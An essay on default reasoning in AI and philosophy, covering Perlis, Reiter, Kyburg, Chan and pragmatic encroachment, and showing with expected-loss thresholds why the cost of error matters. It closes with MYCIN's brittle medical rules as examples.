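Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, separates the steps that a default rule usually runs together:

1. Bird(Tweety)
2. Unknown(¬Flies(Tweety))
3. Bird(x) ∧ Unknown(¬Flies(x)) → Tentative(Flies(x))
4. Tentative(Flies(x)) → Flies(x)
5. Flies(Tweety)

Perlis calls line 2 an oracle because no general procedure can establish it. Line 3 is the default itself, and Nutter's logic would stop at its tentative conclusion. Line 4 is the jump, where the program starts to treat that conclusion as true. Reiter's bird rule combines lines 3 and 4 in one step, so the jump is easy to miss.

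If Tweety turns out to be an ostrich, the program also needs a step that Perlis calls a fix, which suppresses "Tweety flies" and records that Tweety is atypical. Default logic and circumscription have no such step. They start again from the enlarged set of facts and keep no trace of the earlier mistake.

Perlis uses a definition of belief to explain why an agent jumps to conclusions. An agent believes a statement if it is willing to use it as a step in reasoning toward a plan of action. Suppose you left your car on a street. If you walk there without considering any alternative, you believe that the car is where you left it, even if you would admit that someone may have moved it. If you also check the bus timetable in case the car is gone, you believe only that the car is probably there.

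By this definition, putting "presumably" in front of a sentence changes nothing if the program then plans as though the rest of the sentence were true. Perlis therefore thinks contradictions between tentative conclusions are serious. We can say without contradiction that there is some evidence Nixon is a pacifist and some that he isn't, but no single plan can rely on both conclusions.

Chan (1992) points out in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox* that the definition has a weakness, because what people do depends on what they have to gain or lose as well as on what they believe. Perlis saw part of this difficulty, noting that a smoker may believe smoking is dangerous and carry on anyway. Perlis suggests looking for a situation in which nothing else interferes, such as the smoker advising a 12-year-old niece who wants to start. Such situations are rare, though, and someone who checks the bus timetable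 may do so only because they have an important appointment.

### Believing that some of one's beliefs are false

An agent that jumps to conclusions will sometimes be wrong, and a sensible one should know this. David Israel (1980) used that observation against the whole field in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, where he attributed the new logics to "a confusion of proof-theoretic with epistemological issues". In other words, he thought they confused the question of what follows from what with the question of what one should believe.

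*Real Rules of Inference* (Loui, 1986) quotes Israel's example, modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Israel thought it was a bad policy for forming beliefs, because you may have overwhelming reasons to reject q. If you believe that Roger is an unplucked bird and that unplucked birds have feathers, and then see bare skin, you should probably reconsider whether Roger is an unplucked bird. These beliefs can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up.

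Chan replies that this criticism is too demanding, because a nonmonotonic logic is meant only to extend a set of beliefs with default assumptions, not to be a general theory of what to believe.

Israel's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a rational agent's beliefs can't all be true together, because any such agent will believe that some of its beliefs are false. If so, a program using Reiter's rule could never apply a default, because inconsistent beliefs entail every sentence, including the negation of every default's justification.

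Perlis found a gap in the argument. Suppose an agent believes α, β, and "at least one of my beliefs is false". To derive a contradiction, the agent would have to know that these three are its only beliefs, and that would be a fourth belief. An agent can't easily get a complete list of its own beliefs.

It can keep a list of its default conclusions, however, and Perlis used this to repair the argument. Suppose a program has concluded by default, of each of 100 birds, that it flies. Write Fᵢ for "bird i flies". Perlis calls the program recollective if it remembers which default conclusions it has drawn and which of them it still holds. It is Socratic if it believes that at least one of those it still holds is false. If these 100 are the only ones, a program with both properties believes

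F₁, F₂, …, F₁₀₀

¬(F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ F₁₀₀)

and these can't all be true. Perlis's own example is a zoo keeper with a written record of 1,000 birds. The theorem is general: no reasoner that is both recollective and Socratic can be consistent.

McDermott and Doyle's nonmonotonic logic and Reiter's default logic both deal badly with the simple admission that a default rule has exceptions. In McDermott and Doyle's logic, the bird rule is an axiom saying that every bird flies if its flying is consistent with the program's beliefs. Adding that some bird is an exception to the axiom contradicts it immediately. Reiter's logic stays consistent if we add only that at least one of the 100 birds doesn't fly, but it then has 100 extensions, each with a different flightless bird. A sceptical program, which accepts only what holds in every extension, can't conclude that any particular bird flies. It does conclude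 that exactly one doesn't, although the premise was "at least one".

Perlis concluded that common sense is inconsistent, and that researchers should build systems that can notice a contradiction and recover from it. Chan thinks this is unnecessary. A rational agent doesn't have to believe that some of its beliefs are false, only that some are possibly or probably false. "Each of these birds flies" and "I may be wrong about one of them" are consistent.

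### How presumptions add up

Whether Chan's reply succeeds depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong. Suppose that each bird has a 95% chance of flying, and that the birds are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all 100 fly is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Even much more reliable presumptions add up to an unreliable whole:

| Number of birds | Chance that all fly, if each is 95% likely to | Chance that all fly, if each is 99% likely to |
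|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

In the 95% case, the agent should be 99.4% sure that at least one of its 100 conclusions is false. If 95% is enough for it to accept "bird 1 flies", it's hard to see why 99.4% isn't enough for it to accept "at least one of these birds doesn't fly". Accepting both kinds of conclusion would bring back Perlis's contradiction. Chan's agent remains consistent only because it drops "probably" from its conclusions about the birds but keeps it in its admission that at least one of them is wrong.

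Neither Reiter's logic nor Nutter's would detect the problem. "All 100 birds fly" is consistent with the facts, so Reiter's program concludes it. Nutter's rules derive p(F₁ ∧ … ∧ F₁₀₀) from pF₁, …, pF₁₀₀. With only a single p in front, the user gets the same warning on a conclusion that is 0.6% likely to be true as on one that is 95% likely.

The 0.6% depends on the birds being independent. If all 100 hatched from one clutch and share whatever would keep them from flying, the chance that all of them fly could be as high as 95%. If we know that exactly five of the 100 can't fly, the chance is zero. Nutter makes the same point with coin tosses. "Toss 1 will be heads", "toss 1 will be tails" and "toss 2 will be tails" are each 50% likely. The chance that toss 1 is heads and toss 2 is tails is 25%, but toss 1 can't be both heads and tails. A default doesn't specify how its exceptions are connected,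 so a program can't tell from its defaults alone which case it is in.

### Lotteries and thresholds

The lottery paradox, which Poole found in default reasoning, comes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg and concerns a natural rule for turning probabilities into beliefs. Loui states it as follows, where K is what the agent already accepts and ε is a small number:

accept h if and only if Pr(h | K) > 1 − ε

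If an agent accepts every claim whose chance of being false is below 1%, then in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it accepts for each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. For any threshold ε above zero, the same contradiction arises if the lottery has more than 1/ε tickets.

It is impossible for every lottery ticket to lose, whereas it is only very unlikely that every bird flies. Reiter's consistency test therefore stops the program before it presumes that the last ticket loses. By then the program has presumed that the other 999 lose, so each extension implies that the remaining ticket wins, which has one chance in a thousand of being right.

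Kyburg's own solution was to accept each statement about a ticket but refuse to join them with "and". This gives up one of the four properties that Poole proved incompatible. Loui thinks experience supports Kyburg, because people have found short conjunctions of accepted statements fairly safe and very long ones unsafe. The same caution applies to modus ponens. With a threshold of 95%, "p" and "if p then q" may each be 96% likely while q is only 92% likely, so an agent could accept both premises and rightly not accept the conclusion.

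The 100 birds resemble the preface paradox, in which an author stands by every statement in a book but writes in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, proposed a theory that distinguishes such cases from lotteries. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argued that Pollock's approach fails on the lottery for the same reason as the logics that Poole criticized.

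In *Evaluating Defaults*, Kyburg and Teng reintroduce probabilities into default logic. They call a default δ-valid if its conclusion is false in at most a proportion δ of the relevant situations in which it applies. If at least 95% of birds fly and we know nothing more, the rule that birds fly is valid with an error tolerance of 5%. The conclusion is still "Tweety flies" rather than "Tweety probably flies", so that later rules can use it as a premise.

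A set of valid rules can still produce an implausible extension. *Sequential Thresholds* (Teng, 1997) describes a method that guards against this. After drawing each conclusion, the program sets aside the situations in which that conclusion is false. It may apply another default only if the new conclusion is true in a large enough share of the remaining situations.

Their example is Poole's list of bird species. Suppose there are 20 equally common species and the threshold is 85%. The program can conclude that Tweety isn't a penguin, which is 95% likely. That leaves 19 species, and ruling out the next one is slightly riskier. After it has ruled out 14, six are left, and ruling out another would be right only five times in six, or 83%, so the program stops. Reiter's logic in effect has no threshold, so it would continue until only the canary was left.

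This is better than concluding that Tweety is a canary, but the program's 14 conclusions are all true only if Tweety belongs to one of the six remaining species, and the chance of that is 30%. That is far below 85%, even though each conclusion passes the test given the earlier ones. With the 100 independent birds, the test never blocks any conclusion, because assuming that 99 birds fly leaves the chance that the last one flies at 95%.

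A stricter program could multiply the chances as it goes and apply the threshold to the product. It would then accept that three of the birds fly, but not a fourth. The order of its list would determine which three. Loui reports that philosophers dislike accepting statements one at a time because it is arbitrary in this way.

Using frequencies also changes which rules count as good. In *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, Neufeld and Poole mention Nutter's example of a spring when most birds are nestlings that can't fly yet. Learning that something is a bird still makes it more likely that it flies, and most people would still agree that birds fly. But the rule that birds fly would fail Kyburg and Teng's test, which seems like the right result for someone about to release a bird from a rooftop.

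Kyburg and Teng compare the threshold to the significance level in a statistical test and assume that people in a given context will have agreed on how high it should be. They consider the choice between 95%, 99% and 99.5% the least of the problems with their approach.

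## Why the cost of error decides whether a default may be acted on

Kyburg and Teng left the threshold for accepting a conclusion to general agreement, but someone who is about to act on the conclusion can calculate it. The answer depends on what they would lose by being wrong. Default logic and circumscription have no place for such a loss, which leads to a short argument:

1. A program may conclude by default that Tweety flies as long as the facts it has don't make Tweety an exception.
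2. Neither the default nor those facts include what anyone will do with the conclusion.
3. Whether it is reasonable to act on a conclusion depends on what an error would cost.
4. Therefore, a single derivation of "Tweety flies" can support both a harmless act and a dangerous one.

The first premise only restates how the logics work. The second is true of any ordinary database about birds. An author could make it false by writing purposes into the rules, but this works badly. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can make that premise exact.

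The harm that an error could cause matters even when "birds fly" is a good rule and the program applied it carefully. "Tweety flies" is just as likely to be true when the act is dangerous as when it is harmless.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that Tweety flies, given everything we know. If we act as if Tweety flies, we gain g if that is right and lose L if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. On average, acting brings

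pg − (1 − p)L

Not acting brings 0, so we should act only if pg > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L/(L + g)

Suppose p is 95%. In a quiz where a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, L equals g and the threshold is 50%, so the contestant should answer that Tweety flies. Suppose instead that a keeper wants to release Tweety from a roof, and losing the bird would be 100 times as bad as a successful release would be good. The threshold is then 100/101, or about 99%. Releasing Tweety brings 0.95g − 0.05 × 100g = −4.05g on average, so the keeper should hold on to the bird.

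If the probability p that the conclusion is right is 95%, the expected gain and loss from acting on it are equal when the loss L from being wrong is 19 times the gain g from being right. If L is larger than that, the conclusion shouldn't be acted on.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors a version of this formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same threshold, with B in place of g and H in place of L. If B is nine times H, a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 10%, even though most patients near that threshold don't have it.

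Few doctors use the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues think one reason is that it leaves out what patients care about, so they add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the threshold. Two patients with identical test results can reasonably make different choices, because how bad an error is depends partly on the patient.

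### When it pays to check first

The keeper could also find out whether Tweety flies before deciding. Suppose a check costs c and always gives the right answer. The keeper then releases Tweety only if Tweety flies, which brings pg − c on average. If p is 95% and c is a tenth of g, the options compare as follows:

| | Quiz answer (L = g) | Release from a roof (L = 100g) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.90g | −4.05g |
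| Don't act | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0.85g | 0.85g |

The contestant should just answer, while the keeper should check. Checking is the best option when p lies between c/g and 1 − c/L, which is 10% to 90% for the quiz and 10% to 99.9% for the roof. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two such limits for medical tests, which usually carry some risk and are not perfectly reliable. The test is worthwhile only between these limits. Below the lower limit the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing.

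An unreliable check is useless if no result could change the decision. If looking through binoculars could raise the chance that Tweety flies to 97% at most, and that is still too low to justify releasing Tweety, the keeper will hold on to Tweety whatever the binoculars show.

Default logic can express a rule for asking questions, such as "ask the keeper whenever you can't tell whether Tweety is a penguin." But a program would follow that rule in the quiz as well as on the roof, because the rule depends only on what the program doesn't know.

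### The cage, where assuming flight is cautious

For McCarthy's cage builder, who has to decide whether to put a top on the cage, "Tweety flies" is the cautious assumption, although it is risky in the roof example. Say the top costs $5 and the bird is worth $500. Adding the top saves a net $495 if Tweety flies and wastes $5 if Tweety doesn't.

| Act that relies on "Tweety flies" | Result if Tweety flies | Result if Tweety doesn't | Threshold for p |
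|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a top on the cage | Saves $495 | Wastes $5 | 1% |
| Answering a quiz question | Gains a point | Loses a point | 50% |
| Releasing Tweety from a roof | Gains g | Loses 100g | 99% |

The builder should assume that Tweety flies even if 98 out of 100 caged birds are penguins. Whether a default is safe therefore depends on how it is used. If the program assumed instead that birds don't fly, its mistakes would be harmless in the roof example but expensive in the cage shop.

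In McCarthy's story, the builder doesn't need to estimate p, because a customer who never mentioned that the bird was a penguin still has to pay for the top. The builder therefore risks nothing by adding it. Under the convention McCarthy states in *Common Sense Reasoning*, a customer has to mention that a bird can't fly if the fact is relevant. Whether it is relevant depends on the order, so someone buying birdseed for a penguin doesn't have to mention it. The convention thus depends on how the conclusion will be used, while the default "birds fly" doesn't.

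The convention also requires somebody who could have mentioned an exception. If the keeper found Tweety on the street, there was no customer to mention a broken wing, so the lack of a report is much weaker evidence that Tweety can fly.

### The zoo keeper's eagles

The cost of error also makes it harder to infer beliefs from behavior. Perlis describes a zoo keeper who has recorded 1,000 birds as healthy and therefore able to fly. The keeper won't leave any cage open and won't point out any particular bird to the vet. Yet the keeper worries when the vet is late for work, believing that some of the birds are ill and can't fly. Perlis takes this to show that the keeper believes of each bird that it can fly, and also believes that some can't.

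Chan offers another explanation, with an example about ten eagles. A laboratory reports that some of them have a virus that prevents them from flying, but it has mixed up the blood samples. Let p now be the chance that a given eagle is sick. Keeping that eagle in the zoo is worth 1 to the keeper, and its health is worth u.

First suppose that an open door does not help a sick eagle. A sick eagle will stay even if the door is open, but a healthy one will escape. If p is the probability that the eagle is too sick to fly, and an escape counts as a loss of 1, then opening the door has an expected loss of 1 − p and closing it has none. The keeper should therefore close the door even when 99% sure that the eagle is too sick to fly, so a closed door is no evidence of whether the keeper believes the eagle can fly.

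In Chan's second scenario, a sick eagle dies if the door is closed and recovers if it is open:

| | Eagle is sick | Eagle is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door | Stays and dies: 1 | Stays healthy: 1 + u |
| Open the door | Stays and recovers: 1 + u | Escapes, healthy: u |

On average, closing is better than opening by

p + (1 − p)(1 + u) − p(1 + u) − (1 − p)u = (1 − p) − pu

If the eagle has a 10% chance of being sick, this comes to 0.9 − 0.1u. It is 0.8 when u is 1, falls to zero when u is 9, and is −1.1 when u is 20. The keeper of an ordinary eagle should close the door. But if the species is endangered and u is above 9, the keeper should open the door for an eagle that is 90% likely to be healthy and fly away. (Chan gives full credit for keeping a dead eagle in the zoo. If a dead eagle is worth nothing, the choice changes at 8.)

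Closing the door gains 1 if the eagle is healthy and loses u if it is not, so it is worth doing only if the chance that the eagle is healthy exceeds u/(u + 1), the same threshold as before. At u = 9, the threshold is 90%.

Chan concludes that we make some default assumptions because they are probably true, and others because it would be too risky to assume that they are false. The existing logics handled only the first kind. Chan is right that people make both kinds, but recording the second kind as beliefs seems a mistake. A keeper who treats all ten of a zoo's eagles as sick, when each has a 10% chance of being sick, would then have to report that the zoo has no healthy eagles, though it probably has about nine.

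People often don't have to choose between the two assumptions. A driver can plan a trip assuming there will be no crash and still wear a seat belt, assuming there will be one. Chan wanted systems that could keep two such sets of beliefs and act on both.

How much harm a mistake does also affects whether a program should be credulous. Suppose exactly one of ten eagles is sick, and a credulous program picks one at random as the sick one and concludes that the other nine are healthy. It has a 10% chance of being right about all ten and a 90% chance of being right about eight, for an average of 8.2. Chan counts this in favor of credulous programs, assuming that mistakes do little harm. But an average of 1.8 conclusions will be wrong, so guessing is worthwhile only if a wrong conclusion does less than about 4.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

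Perlis noticed that a detective with ten murder suspects may sensibly be wary of each of them, however pleasant they seem, but that being wary of 1,000 suspects would be counterproductive. A threshold also explains this difference, which Perlis left open. If one suspect is guilty, each suspect's chance of being the murderer is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. If the harm that a precaution prevents is 100 times as bad as the inconvenience of taking it, the threshold is 1%, so the precaution is justified against each of the ten suspects but not against each of the 1,000.

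### Leaving the decision to a later step

A logician could accept all of this and reply that a logic is only supposed to produce beliefs, and that the cost of error should be considered in the separate step of choosing an action.

This is a reasonable division of labor, but the second step requires p, and the logic supplies only the sentence "Tweety flies". If the second step treats that sentence as true, it in effect sets p to 100%, which is above L/(L + g) however large L is, so it will release Tweety from any roof. It also can't pick out the conclusions that need a second look, because the logic doesn't preserve the difference between a presumption and a known fact, which Nutter wanted to keep.

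Kyburg (1989), in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, proposed dividing knowledge into two bodies. The first holds the evidence, such as measurements and statistics. The second holds whatever is probable enough, given that evidence, to count as practically certain in the context. Suppose an engineer measures a gap as 23.40, using a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Allowing three standard deviations either way, the engineer can be practically certain that the gap is between 23.25 and 23.55, and can design a bridge on that basis. An insurer pricing a policy for a sick patient instead needs the probability that the patient will survive for five years. The second body can supply this too, because it can contain statements about frequencies.

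If something serious depended on whether Tweety can fly, Kyburg would rather have even a vague idea of what proportion of birds fly than be told that birds "typically" do. He also wouldn't bet that Tweety can fly before hearing the odds.

A vague proportion isn't always enough to decide whether to act. If the keeper knows only that between 90% and 99.5% of birds like Tweety can fly, releasing Tweety brings somewhere between −9.1g and +0.495g on average, which could be a loss or a gain. Kyburg acknowledged this problem. He could easily reject an option that is worse than another throughout the range, but he wasn't sure how to choose among the rest.

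### Writing in exceptions, and doing nothing

Another reply is that the author of the bird rule should have been more careful. If releasing birds from roofs is dangerous, the author can make that an exception:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬OnRoof(x) / Flies(x)

The program no longer concludes that a bird on a roof can fly, even though being on a roof has no effect on whether a bird can fly. If the keeper wants to know whether a cage on the roof needs a top, the program now can't conclude that it does, although this was a good use of the default. The author would also have to think of every dangerous use in advance. This brings back the qualification problem, except that the exceptions to list are now purposes instead of flightless birds.

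Recording more real exceptions makes the remaining conclusions more reliable. Suppose that five birds in 100 can't fly, and that the database now identifies four of the five. Of the other 96 birds, 95 can fly, so p rises from 95% to 98.96%. That is still slightly less than the 99.01% needed by the keeper with 100 times as much to lose as to gain. With only ten times as much to lose, the keeper would need 91% and could have released Tweety without the longer list, so whether the list is long enough depends partly on how much the keeper stands to lose.

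A program that does nothing when in doubt still relies on assumptions. A keeper who holds on to Tweety assumes that the roof is a safe place for a bird. If the building is on fire, a Tweety that can't fly will die either way, so releasing it loses nothing (L is zero). The keeper should then let go if there is any chance that Tweety can fly. Likewise, in Chan's second scenario, a keeper who leaves the cages closed as usual kills the sick eagles.

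Statisticians' minimax rule is to choose the act whose worst result is least bad. It forbids releasing Tweety from an ordinary roof if there is even one chance in a million that Tweety can't fly. The philosopher Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called minimax "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule, since it has people act as if nature were working against them. Jeffrey thought maximum caution is sometimes right, but had no account of when.

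### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

So far the cost of error has affected only what to do. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it also affects what a scientist should accept as true. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

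Jeffrey agreed that the consequences of error matter, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. The hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to every use would be too strict where less is at stake. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use the vaccine.

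Jeffrey gives the example of someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely as not to be thick enough for skating. If getting wet is as bad as skating is good, the possible gain and loss, weighted by these odds, are 4 and −1, so the skater should try the ice. If getting wet is ten times as bad, they are 4 and −10, and the skater should stay on the shore.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. A scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% has to accept that the probability is 90%, which is itself a hypothesis, and so has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more the scientist's job than accepting any others. This isn't very satisfying, since the scientist has to report something. Jeffrey admitted that this was a serious difficulty, as were the lack of a satisfactory theory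 of probability and the fact that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. He thought these problems might be fatal to his own view but couldn't save Rudner's.

Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that in an idealized setting where everyone reasons with probabilities, a perfect scientist wouldn't have to make the value judgments Rudner described. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, grants that Rudner's critics were right but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A program that can answer only "flies" or "doesn't fly" has a similar problem, because it can't pass on a probability even if it has one.

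Jeffrey's objection applies to a shared database. The cage builder, the quiz contestant and the keeper all look up the same sentence, but their thresholds for acting on it are 1%, 50% and 99%. If the database accepts "Tweety flies" at 95%, the keeper may lose a bird. If it requires 99%, the builder gets no answer and may leave off a top that was obviously worth $5. Jeffrey's arrangement looks better than Rudner's for this purpose, but it needs someone to supply the probability, and an author who wrote "birds fly" because nobody had counted the birds can't do that.

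### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

In the 2000s several philosophers extended Rudner's idea from acceptance to knowledge (Fantl and McGrath 2009, *Pragmatic Encroachment*). Their view, called "pragmatic encroachment", is that whether you know something can depend on what you stand to lose if you are wrong.

*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) gives the stock example. Hannah makes three sandwiches and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna one is in the middle and the almond butter one is on the right. When a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands over the sandwich on the right, and she seems to know what is in it. If the guest is instead Sarah's nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, she gives him the tuna because she can't tell almond butter from peanut butter by looking. Many people would now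 say that she doesn't know which sandwich is almond butter, although her evidence hasn't changed.

The nephew can eat tuna instead and would only slightly prefer almond butter, so g is tiny while L is his life, and L/(L + g) is very close to 100%. If he were starving and there were no tuna, g would be much larger.

Defenders of encroachment explain such cases by arguing that if you can't rationally act as if something is true, you don't know it. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, adds the example of someone who ordinarily knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada but may no longer seem to know it on a game show with a million dollars at stake. Evidentialists, who hold that what we should believe depends only on our evidence, reply that the evidence about the sandwiches hasn't changed, so Sarah still knows which one is almond butter and the allergy changes only what she should do.

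Evidentialists have to accept the awkward result that Sarah knows the sandwich is harmless and still shouldn't hand it over. Encroachment has an awkward result too, since a keeper who knows in the office that Tweety flies can stop knowing it on the way up to the roof, without having learned anything about Tweety. *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* rejects encroachment but accepts that practical matters can affect how people inquire and form beliefs. That fits the calculation about checking, in which the cost of an error determines whether to look further but doesn't change what the existing evidence supports. Part of the trouble may be the word "stakes". In *What's A(t) Stake?*, Baumann (2024) thinks philosophers have hardly examined it, and he distinguishes the stakes of an event, of knowledge and of an action.

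The two views differ on which part of a program with a default rule should account for the loss from a mistake. On the evidentialist view, the program may keep its conclusion that Tweety flies, but whatever chooses its acts has to take account of p, L and g. Under encroachment, the logic itself has to change, because the program shouldn't reach that conclusion on the roof. On both views, the keeper shouldn't let go of Tweety, so the argument from the four numbered lines doesn't depend on which is right.

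Ross and Schroeder accept encroachment for the sake of argument, but their explanation of it is useful even to someone who doesn't. They start from the fact that nobody can weigh every possibility. In their example, Renzo has to return a DVD and can take an express train for $3 or a local one for $2. The local train is as likely as not to skip his stop, which would mean a $5 fine, so it costs him $4.50 on average and he takes the express. He ignores the chance, say one in 10,000, that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. Including it would double the outcomes he has to compare from four to eight, and would change the average costs only to $4.5002 for the local and $3.0003 for the express. With ten such possibilities he would have over 4,000 outcomes, too many to compare before the shop closed.

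Even someone who calculates expected losses has to treat many uncertain things as true, and can't stop each time to calculate whether to do so. Ross and Schroeder conclude that believing something is, at least in part, having an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, though a noticeable risk can override that disposition. They suggest judging such dispositions by how well they balance the effort of thinking against the quality of the decisions. Doyle proposed judging default assumptions similarly.

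This is probably the most realistic of these accounts for an agent with limited time. But the disposition is itself a kind of default, and the high cost of an error is its exception. The agent will make that exception only if it notices the cost. If nobody has told Sarah about her nephew's allergy, she will give him the sandwich on the right as readily as she gave it to her friend.

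## Rules applied outside their conditions: MYCIN and language models

In the sandwich example, Sarah can change what she does once someone mentions the allergy. A program can do this only if it can represent how harmful an error would be. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, had almost no way to represent this.

Many of MYCIN's rules were generalizations with exceptions, like "birds fly", and they went wrong in similar ways. MYCIN did not use default logic, which Reiter published later, and had none of its extensions or consistency tests. The program never went into routine use, so its critics worked from trial runs and imagined patients.

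### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN covered meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and bacterial infections of the blood. A doctor answered its questions about the patient's age and sex, the suspected organisms, the site of infection, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and the program then recommended a course of antibiotics. Its builders had first tried storing medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, they turned to if-then rules largely because similar techniques had worked in DENDRAL, an earlier program for analyzing chemical compounds.

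*Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical rule for an organism that nobody has identified for certain. If the organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which is not a probability but MYCIN's measure of how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

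MYCIN's rules worked well on the cases they were meant for. McCarthy reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases who did the task in the same way.

To decide whether a rule applied, MYCIN worked backward from the rule's conditions, using other rules where it could and asking the doctor where it couldn't. One rule for bacterial meningitis makes E. coli a suspect if the patient is taking steroids. In a sample consultation about a patient named J. Smith, MYCIN didn't ask about steroids directly. It had these two rules:

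1. If the patient is not a compromised host (someone with weakened defenses), the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received steroids.

MYCIN asked whether J. Smith was a compromised host. The doctor typed "no", and MYCIN concluded with the maximum certainty of 1.0 that J. Smith had not received steroids. If the doctor had forgotten a prescription, J. Smith would have been an unrecorded exception, and MYCIN would have dropped the steroid rule without asking the question that could have corrected the mistake.

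Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found more assumptions of this kind while trying to turn MYCIN into GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. Alcoholism makes some infections more likely, and one rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age check is in effect a default that children and teenagers aren't alcoholics. The rule's author wrote it as an ordinary condition, so nothing in the program distinguished it from something true by definition, such as that a patient who has had no surgery has had no heart surgery. Clancey suggested giving the link between age and alcoholism its own certainty factor.

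### The cholera patient

McCarthy showed that MYCIN could give bad advice. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

MYCIN could give this advice even if all its information about cholera bacteria and tetracycline was correct. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that MYCIN didn't account for the damaged intestines, which go on losing fluid while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria. This loss is likely to be fatal. Representing two processes that run at the same time was an unsolved problem in AI, and MYCIN wasn't built to do it. Its rules led straight from facts about the patient to a drug, without predicting what would happen to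 the patient.

The doctors who supplied those rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program. MYCIN could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about death. A doctor couldn't ask it what harm penicillin might do to a patient.

MYCIN failed more safely when it had no entry for an organism. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, so a doctor who typed in the name of the bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That was unhelpful, but the doctor would know to look elsewhere. Cholera was a worse failure, and a clear case of brittleness, because MYCIN did have an entry for it and so produced a recommendation that looked just like its advice on meningitis.

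McCarthy added, however, that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. The physician will presumably know that the diarrhea needs treatment too, and will look elsewhere for how to treat it.

The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about how far to rely on this. He asked whether it would be all right to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some thought so, if there were a way to keep the database current. Others thought MYCIN was far from usable outside experiments, because it gave no sign of its limits. McCarthy suspected that this opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots, but he acknowledged that even MYCIN's narrow field might require some common sense.

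Both groups could be right about different ways of using the program. To a doctor, the cholera advice is incomplete. If a hospital connected MYCIN to a machine that dispensed drugs and left the patient alone with it, the same advice would be deadly.

### The rule against tetracycline for children

Another of MYCIN's rules concerns the same drug:

If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

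The reason is not in the rule. Clancey reconstructed it:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discolored.
4. This is an undesirable change in the body.
5. Therefore, don't give the child tetracycline.

MYCIN had only the first and last steps of this argument. Clancey thought experts had a good reason to skip the steps in between, because those steps hardly vary from one patient to the next. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. So a doctor treating an ordinary child probably does much the same as MYCIN.

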